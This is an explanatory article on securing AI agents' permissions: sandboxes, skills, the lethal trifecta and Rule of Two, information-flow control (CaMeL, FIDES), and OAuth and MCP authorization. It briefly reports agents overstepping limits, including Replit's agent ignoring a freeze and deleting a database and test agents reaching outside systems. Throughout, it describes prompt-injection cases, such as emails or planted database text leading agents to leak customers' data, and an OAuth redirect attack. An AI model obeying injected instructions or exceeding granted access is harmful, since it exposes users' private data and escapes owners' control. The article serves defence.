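An allowlist, which names the domains that commands may contact, is a compromise. The one OpenAI uses for its own staff's work with Codex allows expected domains, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But an allowlist doesn't control which data commands send to the permitted domains. Anthropic gives `github.com` as an example of a domain so broad that data could be sent out through it, since anyone can store files there. Anthropic also acknowledges that a program might reach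 a host that isn't on the list, because Claude Code's filter by default relies on the domain name the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic.

A user can also believe that a filter is working when it is off. In Codex's settings as of June 2026, network access and the filter had separate switches. Someone who turned on network access without turning on the filter gave commands unrestricted access to the internet.

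Keeping secrets out of the environment protects them even if the other limits fail. The cloud version of Codex makes configured secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. A secrets manager alone is not enough because, as OpenAI points out, the agent's code can read a password once other software has placed it in the environment.

When a task needs a credential while the agent is working, OpenAI recommends a credential broker, a program outside the agent's environment that adds the credential to approved requests as they leave. Anthropic's cloud sessions handle a user's GitHub token similarly. A broker prevents a script from copying the credential, but the script can still misuse any request the broker accepts. The shop would also have to route each service through the broker and adapt programs that expect to find a password in a file.

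### Disposable machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and Anthropic describes a dedicated one as the strongest separation among its options. A container is weaker because it shares the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could expose the host. Either can be deleted after each job, so that an altered setting cannot affect the next job and one customer's spreadsheet is gone before another customer's arrives.

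If the machine is deleted after each job, the agent loses its installed packages and temporary data, and each job starts more slowly. Somebody also has to move the results out, and a harmful file may come out with them. If the environment has write access to a real project folder, the agent can change the real code, and deleting the machine does not undo those changes. Data can also leave while the machine is still running. OpenAI warns that if Codex has full access inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

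In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside organisations' systems, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

### What runs outside the sandbox

A sandbox may cover only part of an agent. As of November 2026, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, while the program's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) run directly on the user's computer. If the user blocks commands from reading a file in the sandbox settings, the built-in reading tool can still open it. A permission rule against reading the file blocks both. Anthropic also offers a wrapper, in beta, that places the whole program inside a sandbox. Codex's permission profiles are similarly limited, since connectors, MCP servers and browser control follow separate settings.

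Some commands also run outside the sandbox by design. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users who need it have to let it run outside. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may ask to run it again without the sandbox, though a setting can prevent this.

The products also differ in what happens when the sandbox fails. As of May 2026, if Claude Code's sandbox could not start, the program showed a warning and ran commands unsandboxed, unless the user had set it to treat this as an error. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command when the system cannot enforce the selected policy. Refusing is safer when an agent works overnight and nobody is there to read a warning.

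### Agent skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that a user adds to an agent for a particular kind of work. The agent first sees a short description of the skill. If a request seems to match, the agent loads the full instructions and runs the scripts as needed, with the agent's permissions. If a shop installs a skill for converting spreadsheets, the skill's publisher can in effect write commands for the shop's command line.

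Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent that loads skills to a web page that loads scripts from other sites. A browser confines each script according to where it came from, but an agent does not confine a skill's instructions as strictly.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often skills do more than users ask. One skill in its collection, "deep-work", records and charts periods of concentrated work. It also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram and to collect network settings and command history for sending out, none of which a user requests by asking for last week's chart.

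Under their definition, a skill's action is over-privileged if the user's request does not authorize it or if the agent could complete the task without it. The definition applies to actions such as reading sensitive data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. Because the definition depends on the request, sending the chart to Telegram would be fine if the user had asked for that.

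To apply the definition, their program, also called SkillScope, first maps a skill's instructions and code as one graph of actions. A language model marks the actions that may exceed the skill's stated purpose. The program then generates user requests that should lead to each marked action. For each request, it runs the skill twice, once intact and once with the action removed. A model judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the second run still completed the task.

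SkillScope confirmed that 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or about one in ten, were over-privileged. In 5,092 of these, the problem was only in the written instructions, so a scan of the scripts would have missed it. The total includes careless designs and unnecessary actions, so it is not a count of malicious skills.

From a manual check of 300 flagged skills, the researchers estimated that about 94% of all flags were correct. In a separate test on 200 labelled skills, SkillScope caught 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 others. At that error rate, it would raise about 3,700 false alarms across the marketplaces, whereas the manual check implies fewer than 400. The harmless skills in the test were probably harder to judge than typical ones, which could explain the difference.

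SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an excessive action runs only when the user's request calls for it. In the 95 skills it had detected, this reduced the cases of over-privilege by 89%, from 472 to 54. The rewritten skills completed all 249 legitimate tasks in the test, compared with only 144 for skills with the actions deleted. The reduction carried over to commercial agents, with 34 of 279 over-privileged actions still occurring in Claude Code and 29 in Codex.

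Much of this enforcement depends on a model following a written condition, like the freeze that Replit's agent ignored. Wu and colleagues found that some excessive actions persisted because the surrounding text distracted the agent from the condition. A container without a network connection would stop "deep-work" from sending anything to Telegram, regardless of its instructions, including the chart that a user wanted to send.

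## How separate permissions combine

A developer could review the support agent's tools one at a time and approve them all. Reading mail and looking up orders don't change anything, and a reply goes to a customer who is waiting for one. But when the agent has all these tools, a line in one customer's email can make it look up another customer's order and send the result to the first. A developer reviewing each tool separately would miss this, because the lookup tool can't send anything and the order isn't in the mailbox.

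### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described an early case of what he called the confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. In Hardy's case, the program was a compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run. It had permission to write in the system folder where it kept usage statistics, and that folder also held the billing records. A user without access to the folder asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

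The operating system checked which program was writing but could not check for whom. Similarly, a database that receives a query from the support agent can check which agent sent it but not for whom. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), therefore tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent is also a less predictable deputy than a compiler because, as Wei and Xiong point out, a model generates its judgment.

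Meta's support assistant for Instagram helped people who were locked out of their accounts. It could trigger a password reset, which gives control of an account to whoever receives the reset message. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that at the end of May 2026, instructions for misusing the assistant spread on Telegram, and attackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

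In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta maintains that the assistant worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address a person supplied belonged to the account. A filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026) puts the number of people affected at 20,225 and dates the breach to 17 April, six weeks before Meta discovered it. That total may be too high, since Meta calls its Nebraska count an upper bound that could include owners who reset their own passwords. Accounts with two-factor authentication were safe from the takeover.

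Meta's distinction helps locate the bug, but the design was risky regardless of where the bug was. A stranger could ask for a reset and the assistant could start one, with only a single check to prevent misuse. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection because the attackers had simply asked for a reset. Training the model to ignore hidden instructions would therefore have done little to stop them. Meta disabled the assistant and promised to fix the address check before relaunching it.

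### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives developers a short test for one class of attack. They check an agent for three things: private data it can read, text that an attacker could have written, and a channel for sending information out. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into collecting private data and sending it out.

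Willison's example is a GitHub tool server that supplied all three by itself. It could read public issues, which anyone can write, and it could also read private code repositories. It could then create pull requests, proposed changes that can make the private material public. More often, users assemble the combination from several connectors without noticing. The outward channel is the easiest part to overlook, because even a tool that only loads images from the web can send out stolen data in an image's address. When researchers report such an attack, vendors usually close the outward channel, but they can't do that for a set of tools that a user has put together.

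Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the test into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as issuing a refund. An agent that needs all three properties should not run on its own, and Meta requires human approval or another reliable form of validation. Meta's example is an email assistant, which could comply by reading only mail from trusted senders, by working without real data, or by sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The shop's support agent has to answer strangers about their orders, so the first two options would prevent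 it from doing its job, and only restrictions on sending remain.

The two tests differ most in what they do about harmful actions.

| Case | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's email makes the agent send out a stranger's order | Warns | Warns |
| A stranger has the Instagram assistant reset an account | Warns only if the reset message counts as private data | Warns |
| Replit's agent empties a database with no attacker involved | No warning | No warning |

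In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), an issue of his newsletter, Willison welcomed the wider rule because the trifecta covers only the theft of data. Posting on a forum as simonw, he then objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A (untrusted input) and C (the power to change things) as safe. An agent with both can do harm even if it has no access to private data.

Meta's definition of B partly answers this objection. B covers sensitive systems, so an agent without it should be able to change only things that don't matter, such as a test environment. But somebody has to decide which systems are sensitive. If the shop regards its public product pages as harmless, it might let an agent read customer reviews and edit those pages. A single malicious review could then cause the agent to set every price to a cent, even though no data would leak.

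Neither test covers the Replit deletion, because it needed only B and C. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

The rule also depends on where a session ends. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then open internal systems once its outward channels have been permanently shut off. This order works because the agent can no longer send anything out, even though hostile text may still be in its context. An agent with long-term memory could save an injected instruction during a session without private data and read it back in a session that has some, even though each session would satisfy the rule separately. One of the eleven real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues examine used ChatGPT's long-term memory.

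### Counting the paths

Each route by which an agent could leak data needs an untrusted input to carry the attacker's instruction, a private source to take data from, and an outward channel to send it through. The number of routes is the number of untrusted inputs multiplied by the number of private sources and the number of outward channels.

Suppose the support agent started out in a chat window on the shop's website. It had four private sources: the customer table, the order table, the refund records and the files on its server. It had three untrusted inputs: chat messages, uploaded files and the delivery notes that customers type at checkout. Its two outward channels were the chat reply and the network connection of its scripts. The shop then connected the mailbox, which is a private source, an untrusted input and an outward channel.

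| Agent | Private sources | Untrusted inputs | Outward channels | Possible paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mailbox | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| With the mailbox | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| With the mailbox, all outward channels removed | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the mailbox raises the number of paths from 24 to 60. Only one of the 36 new paths uses the mailbox alone, when an email makes the agent send out other emails. The other 35 combine the mailbox with tools that the shop had already approved, so a reviewer who examined the mailbox separately would miss them.

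With the mailbox connected, removing one outward channel eliminates the most paths, leaving 40, compared with 45 after removing one untrusted input and 48 after removing one private source. Removing any entire group leaves no paths, but a support agent with no outward channel can only prepare answers for someone else to send.

These figures are counts of possible paths, not probabilities. An attacker can do far more with a long email than with a forty-character delivery note, and a path to the refund records matters more than one to a folder of blank forms. The count also excludes actions that leak no data. Lecture slides from UT Austin use a broader scheme that pairs each source of influence with a dangerous "sink", such as a command line or a cloud service. If the agent can issue refunds, change addresses and run scripts, pairing its four untrusted inputs with these three actions gives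 twelve pairs, and all twelve remain after the shop has closed every outward channel.

### Labels that travel with the data

The shop cannot remove any of the three groups, so it needs to block particular paths and leave the rest open. Detecting malicious text is an unreliable way to do this. In a study summarized in Willison's newsletter, fourteen researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with attacks that they adapted along the way. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority of the twelve.

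Information-flow control labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may see it, and anything made from the data inherits those labels. Software refuses a tool call when the labels forbid the destination, so it doesn't have to recognize an attack.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how the labels combine. A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers, and a text made from two sources may go only to people on both lists. If Ana's order has the readers {shop, Ana} and Ben's has {shop, Ben}, a message containing both has only

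{shop, Ana} ∩ {shop, Ben} = {shop}

and the agent cannot send it to either customer. An integrity label is simpler. Data is trusted or untrusted, and a mixture is untrusted if any part of it is.

Two rules use these labels. The first permits a consequential action only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. The second allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second rule keeps Ben's order from Ana, whatever instructions she hides in her email.

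Under the first rule, the model's whole context becomes untrusted as soon as it reads a customer's email, and so does everything it decides afterwards. A support agent could therefore do very little after opening its mail. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, are two ways to avoid this problem.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models, an idea that Willison had proposed in 2023. The first model sees the trusted request but none of the outside material, and writes a short program to carry it out. The second model reads the outside material but has no tools. For a request to answer the latest message in a conversation, the program might look like this:

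```python
mail = read_mail(conversation=881)
number = second_model("Find the order number", mail)
order = lookup_order(number)
send_reply(conversation=881, text=order.status)
```

The email cannot add a fifth line to the program, but it can still make the second model return Ben's order number instead of Ana's, and the program would then look up the wrong order. CaMeL therefore needs labels as well as two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, explains that an interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their labels to a policy, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny". With a suitable policy, the last line fails because Ana is not a permitted reader of Ben's order.

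The first model has to write its program before it receives any results, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. It also has to set out the steps in advance, which is difficult when an email might contain any request.

#### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns data that would make the context untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data.

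If the next step depends on the contents, the model can have an isolated second model answer a question about them in a fixed format. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. In the shop, the second model could sort each email into "order status", "refund", "new address" or "other", and the agent could act on the category. A customer can still choose her email's category, but she has a right to do that anyway.

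### Benchmark results and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) environments. The benchmark plants attackers' instructions in the data. An ordinary agent built on GPT-4o allowed 152 attacks to succeed, compared with 21 for FIDES without its policy checks and none for FIDES with them.

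The last result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled a data field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The labels were therefore guaranteed to match the attacks. In a real shop, somebody would have to realize that the delivery notes in its own database come from strangers.

The checks also prevented a lot of legitimate work. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

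| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, or 16 points more with o1, a stronger model. But a company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with the unprotected agent it already has. Averaged over the four environments, adding FIDES reduces the GPT-4o agent's completion rate from 84% to 50%. Some of that loss comes from the model confusing variable names, which newer models should do less. The rest is deliberate, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent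 when the file is untrusted.

CaMeL appears to reduce task performance less, although estimates differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured a larger loss on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialist agents. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They turned off CaMeL's data policies, and enforcing them would presumably reduce task completion further.

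Labels have gaps even when the policies are on. FIDES controls the data that an agent sends but not what an observer can infer from its choices. If the agent writes to a debt collector only when a payment has failed, the collector can infer the failure from receiving any message. Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that both designs assume tools with a clear meaning. The order lookup has a clear meaning, but a command line doesn't, because a script can read several files, mix them and write the result somewhere else. The cautious solution is to give the script's output the strictest labels of everything it could have read, but on an employee's laptop, most of the output could then not be sent.

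### Permissions spread across several agents

If the shop split the support agent into three, with one agent for the database, one for sending messages and one to coordinate them, each would have only part of the trifecta. The shop could still be at risk, because the agents have to pass text to each other and that text can contain an instruction.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, and a user asked the coordinator agent to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague named Julie. The database agent and the coordinator both handled the planted text as data, as CaMeL requires. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planning model read the planted text as part of a trusted request.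 The messaging agent sent Julie the summary and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Such attacks rarely succeeded on a version of AgentDojo that the researchers adapted for several agents. CaMeL on each agent reduced the average success rate of all attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another in this way. Without CaMeL, the rate varied widely by model, from 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1 to 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, and the researchers caution that GPT-5.5 may not withstand an attacker who adapts.

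Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Limits on individual agents can also fail to restrict what the agents do together, even when nobody is attacking. Wei and Xiong give the example of two agents that are each allowed one purchase for the same task, and so buy the same item twice. The limit has to apply to the whole task, with one count shared between the agents. Software that checks each call separately doesn't keep such a count unless somebody builds it in.

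In a large company, different teams may set up dozens of agents without comparing their permissions. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to search for dangerous combinations before the agents run. The method arranges the company's systems in a tree of divisions and departments, and calculates the distance between two permissions as

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest division that contains both systems, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 for how sensitive they are. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top of the tree. With a sensitivity factor of 1.75, permissions in the two departments are 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, apart. The example company allows a single agent a span of up to 0.5.

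In the example, one agent requests the release of a restricted item and writes the evidence for the review. A second agent reads the evidence and decides. Both stay within the limit, even after Parisel's method adds the permissions of any agent that each can influence. But the first agent can shape the decision on its own request. The method flags the pair because one agent writes what the other reads, and the reader controls something the writer has requested.

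The same example shows a weakness in the method. It considers a pair only if their permissions span at least a threshold that the company chooses, here also about 0.22. This pair reaches the threshold only because the deciding agent can also read an Engineering deployment policy that has nothing to do with the request. Without that permission, the span falls to about 0.05 and the method no longer flags the pair, although the first agent still writes the evidence for its own request. Parisel used an invented company and did not measure real ones, so it is unknown how many dangerous pairs the method would miss in practice or how many harmless ones it would flag.

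## Credentials and scopes

An agent can only have a dangerous combination of permissions if somebody has granted each one, and most are granted before the agent starts its first task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five levels at which a developer can narrow an agent's privileges. The examples here apply those levels to the shop.

| Level | What the developer limits | Example for the support agent |
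|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | No tool for deleting orders |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No refund call while answering a question about opening hours |
| Argument | The object, recipient, path or amount in a call | No refund larger than the order's total |
| Data | How much of a result returns to the model | No telephone number in the lookup result |
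| Delegation | What a sub-agent, started for part of the job, receives | No mail tool for an agent that only sorts complaints |

Like the tool inventory, credentials and scopes mostly limit which operations an agent can use, but the service enforces them rather than the harness. They usually don't restrict when the agent may use a permitted operation or which arguments it may pass.

### Whose identity the agent uses

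When a service receives a credential, it looks up the identity the credential belongs to and applies that identity's permissions. The shop can connect its agent under an employee's own account, a service account (an account for programs) shared by several programs, or an identity created for this agent alone.

| Identity | What the agent can reach | What the service's log shows | How the shop revokes access |
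|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's own account | Everything she can open, unless scopes limit it | Her name, often with nothing to separate her actions from the agent's | Withdraw the agent's grant, or change her password if the agent logs in with it |
| A shared service account | Whatever any of the programs using it needs | The account's name, but not which program acted | Replace the shared secret, which interrupts every program that uses it |
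| The agent's own identity | What the shop has granted to this agent | The agent, but not the person it acted for unless the shop records that too | Disable one identity |

The employee's account is the quickest to set up, and it suits a personal assistant that works only for her, but it is a poor fit for the support agent. If she also handles the payroll, the agent may be able to open the wage files, and if she leaves and the shop closes her account, the agent stops answering customers. Running agents on employees' accounts also makes them hard to find, and a company can't shut down an agent it doesn't know about. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "shadow agent" for an agent that nobody has registered, which may run on an employee's grants or on keys stored on her computer.

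Microsoft's guidance for companies that deploy agents recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. It warns that sharing secrets between agents erases accountability and makes revocation slow and incomplete. If the support agent shares an account with the program that prints invoices, no one can tell from the log which of them read a customer's record.

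A dedicated identity also creates a risk, because everyone who can talk to the agent can try to use its permissions. Suppose warehouse staff can also question the support agent. A packer who has no access to refund records could ask the agent for them, and the database would allow the request because the agent has access. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, a page of guidance from Amazon's cloud division, recommends passing the user's identity along with each call, so that the service behind the tool can apply the user's limits as well as the agent's. The packer would then get only what both he and the agent may read. Customers have no accounts in the shop's database, so the row policy on the customer number has to limit their access instead.

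The log should also identify both the agent and any user it acted for. Microsoft advises recording these along with the agent's role and scope, the resource, the action, the time, and an identifier that links the tool call to its effect in the other system. If the log contains only the model's replies, an investigator can't use it to establish who authorized a deletion.

Revoking an agent's access is also more complicated than closing a former employee's account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists finished tasks, removed tools, changed prompts or models, corrupted memory and suspected injections among the reasons for revoking access. It recommends separate states for suspended and retired agents, so that a company can stop an agent without deleting the records of what it did. It also recommends a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool or a tool server changes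 its descriptions, because either change can extend the agent's reach while its name, owner and code stay the same.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program use a person's account without learning their password. The Agentic AI Foundation, which governs MCP, describes three parties. The authorization server issues a token to the client, the client presents it to the resource server, and the resource server, which holds the data, validates it.

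Suppose the shop wants its agent to track deliveries through an MCP server run by the parcel company. The shop's harness is the client, and the MCP server is the resource server. *Authorization* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, describes the grant as follows.

1. The harness sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it, and its reply names the scope the request needs, here `parcels:read`, and tells the harness how to find the authorization server.
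2. The harness obtains a client identifier, which the authorization server will use to recognise it. It can publish a description of itself at a web address, use an identifier agreed beforehand, or register on the spot.
3. The harness generates a random secret and keeps it. It opens the shop owner's browser at the authorization server and sends along the scope, the address of the MCP server, and a hash of the secret, which is a value that anyone can compute from the secret but nobody can feasibly reverse.
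4. The owner logs in and approves the request.
5. The authorization server sends her browser back to the harness with a code that works once.
6. The harness exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. The authorization server checks the secret against the hash, so a thief who intercepted only the code cannot use it.
7. The harness attaches the token to every request it sends to the MCP server.

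The model takes no part in any of this. In one common format, the decoded token contains fields like these:

```json
{
  "sub": "shop-owner",
  "client_id": "support-harness",
  "aud": "parcel-tracking-server",
  "scope": "parcels:read",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The `scope` field limits which operations the token allows. This token lets the agent track parcels but not order new shipping labels. The scope covers every parcel the shop has ever sent because the parcel company defined it that way.

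The `exp` field gives the token's expiry, here noon UTC on 5 December 2026. AWS recommends that an agent's credentials last between 15 and 60 minutes. At one lookup a second, a thief with a stolen token could retrieve 900 records in 15 minutes and 3,600 in an hour. The harness may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking the owner again. An agent that works overnight needs a refresh token, but a thief who finds it gets access for much longer than 15 minutes. A short lifetime also does little against prompt injection, because the attacker acts through the agent, whose token is always current.

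The `aud` (audience) field names the service the token is valid for. An MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other service, and it must not forward the tokens it receives. Without the audience check, a malicious tool server could use the token the harness sent it to read the shop's parcel data through another service.

Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. An extension called DPoP ties a token to a cryptographic key that stays with the client, so a stolen copy is useless by itself. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) notes that DPoP proves who is sending a request but does not set a policy for what the sender may do.

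### How a restriction gets lost between systems

In Wei and Xiong's example of the summary for Alice, each stage drops part of the user's instruction.

| Stage | What remains of the instruction | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Send this summary to Alice | Nothing |
| The credential | May send mail | The summary and Alice |
| The mail service's check | The token is valid | The task for which the user granted it |

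If an injected instruction makes the agent send the customer table to a stranger, that message passes the last check just as the summary would. A security team would find no fault in any single component. Wei and Xiong conclude that the restriction is lost between components, so good products can combine into a poor system. The same happens in MCP. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an MCP token as binding a client, a user's consent and a set of scopes on one server, which executes a tool call if the token is valid.

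*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that narrower scopes cannot hold an agent to the user's instruction, because a scope covers an operation and the instruction is about a particular use of it. A scope can let an agent make transfers, but it cannot limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. A newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, allows concrete values in a grant, but the agent then needs a new grant for each call, which amounts to asking the user to confirm every step. *Beyond OAuth* calls the mismatch structural, though much of it is a matter of timing. The standard can express "refund €40 on order 48213", but the amount and the order aren't known until the agent has read the customer's email.

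More of the instruction is lost when agents delegate. If a coordinating agent asks a second agent to call a tool, OAuth authenticates the second agent to the tool. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, points out that the token doesn't record who delegated the work. The coordinator also can't narrow a token itself before handing it over. It would have to request a narrower one from the authorization server, and passing on the broad token it already has is easier.

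Scopes enforce the limits they can express. In the controlled experiment in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, broad credentials allowed 1,649 of the sampled requests that compromised models made outside the scope of their task, while three kinds of narrower credential allowed none. With the narrower credentials, the models still made such requests, but the requests had no effect. However, the researchers supplied the correct boundary for each task, and their further test on AgentDojo showed low usefulness. The experiment is good evidence that a service will enforce a boundary once someone has set it, but it does not show how a developer would set one for an unfamiliar task.

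### Authorization in the MCP specification

MCP began in November 2024 with no authentication requirements for remote servers, since developers mostly ran servers on their own computers. Revisions in 2025 added OAuth and then the audience check, but authorization is still optional in the July 2026 version. A server reached over the web should follow the specification if it supports authorization. A server that the harness starts on the same machine should take its credentials from the environment. The agent's scripts may be able to read them there, like any other secret stored in the environment.

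The rules for choosing scopes are meant to achieve least privilege, but they depend on which scopes the server specifies. The server should name the scopes a request needs, and the client should then ask only for those. If the server names none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, this list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use. If a developer carelessly lists every scope the server has, the server will receive tokens that permit everything, even from clients that follow the rules.

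An agent can also request more scopes while it works, which the specification calls step-up authorization. If the support agent tries to order a shipping label with a token for `parcels:read`, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The harness then sends the owner through the grant again. It should request the old scopes together with the new one, because otherwise the agent would lose its ability to track parcels. This saves the owner from having to approve the same scopes twice, but it also means that scopes accumulate. An agent that was allowed to order one label in March can still order labels in December, unless the shop removes the scope.

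The July version also deals with confusion between authorization servers. Its list of changes, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires a client to store its credentials by the server that issued them and never to reuse them with another. It also deprecates dynamic client registration, the on-the-spot option in step 2 of the grant, keeping it only for older authorization servers. Researchers found the most problems with that option.

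### What researchers found on live servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for MCP servers on the public internet. They collected 28,715 candidates from two search engines for connected devices and sent each an MCP greeting, and 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. A manual check of 100 found one mistake.

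| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who finds one of the 3,233 open servers can call its tools. In a random sample, the researchers found mostly tests and demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the 40.55% does not measure how many servers leak such data. But one server in the sample belonged to a company's customer management system. It was meant for internal use, and it let any visitor query more than 5,000 records with names, telephone numbers and addresses.

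*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a higher figure, with 380 of 414 audited servers lacking OAuth, but that count includes servers with fixed tokens. Counted the same way, about 70% of the servers in the larger study lacked OAuth, and different samples may explain the rest of the gap. Some of the fixed tokens in *Exposed by Design* were predictable or even empty, so they gave almost no protection. The audit also found hundreds of command-running tools that required no credential, so a stranger could run programs on those machines without first tricking a model.

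Zhou and colleagues then examined the OAuth servers more closely. They tested 119 and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. In one common form, the server lets anybody register a client and choose where the authorization code goes:

1. The attacker registers a client whose return address is on the attacker's own website.
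2. The attacker sends the shop's owner a link to the genuine login page.
3. She logs in and approves, perhaps because the page displays a familiar name.
4. The server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token to her account.

The secret from step 3 of the grant doesn't help here, because the attacker started the grant and generated the secret.

"Every server tested" excludes most of the 2,428 servers, because the researchers could automate their tests only for the 1,118 that offered dynamic registration. They then removed duplicates, servers that failed to respond properly, and 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which are probably among the better protected. Selecting for dynamic registration also guarantees that a flaw in it will look common. The researchers stopped before touching real users' data, so they confirmed weaknesses but did not complete any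 thefts. However, they checked each flaw by hand, discarding 54 false alarms, and their reports led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A company can learn very little about whether a connector is safe from the words "supports OAuth" in its description.

In 81 of the 119 cases, the MCP server held a second OAuth grant, to another company's service. A connector for a note-taking service, for instance, accepts one token from the harness and uses another to fetch the notes. Both grants have to reflect the user's consent, but the researchers found servers that applied the one-time secret to the first grant and omitted it from the second.

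### The NSA report and NIST's project

In its May 2026 review, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency criticizes the protocol for letting developers connect clients and servers without any access control. The agency also says that many developers who do add authentication still fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to change or delete. The protocol has no way for the two sides to exchange role permissions when they connect, and it leaves the expiry, renewal and revocation of tokens to whoever builds the server.

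One of the NSA's examples is the GitHub server from Willison's account of the lethal trifecta. The user gives the server's tools blanket access to act on her behalf, which may include reading and writing in every repository, public or private. The NSA treats this as a failure of authorization, while Willison stresses the combination of tools. Both descriptions are right, but the authorization problem is easier to fix. If the token had been limited to one public repository, an injected instruction could not have used it to steal private data.

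The NSA also warns that a server can gain new capabilities after the user has approved it, often without a further prompt. It recommends logging every tool call with its parameters and the identities involved, keeping an inventory of agents and tools, filtering outgoing traffic, and scanning a company's own network for unauthorized MCP servers. All of this is work for the company that deploys the agent. The report predates the July specification, which explains how clients should request refresh tokens but still makes authorization optional.

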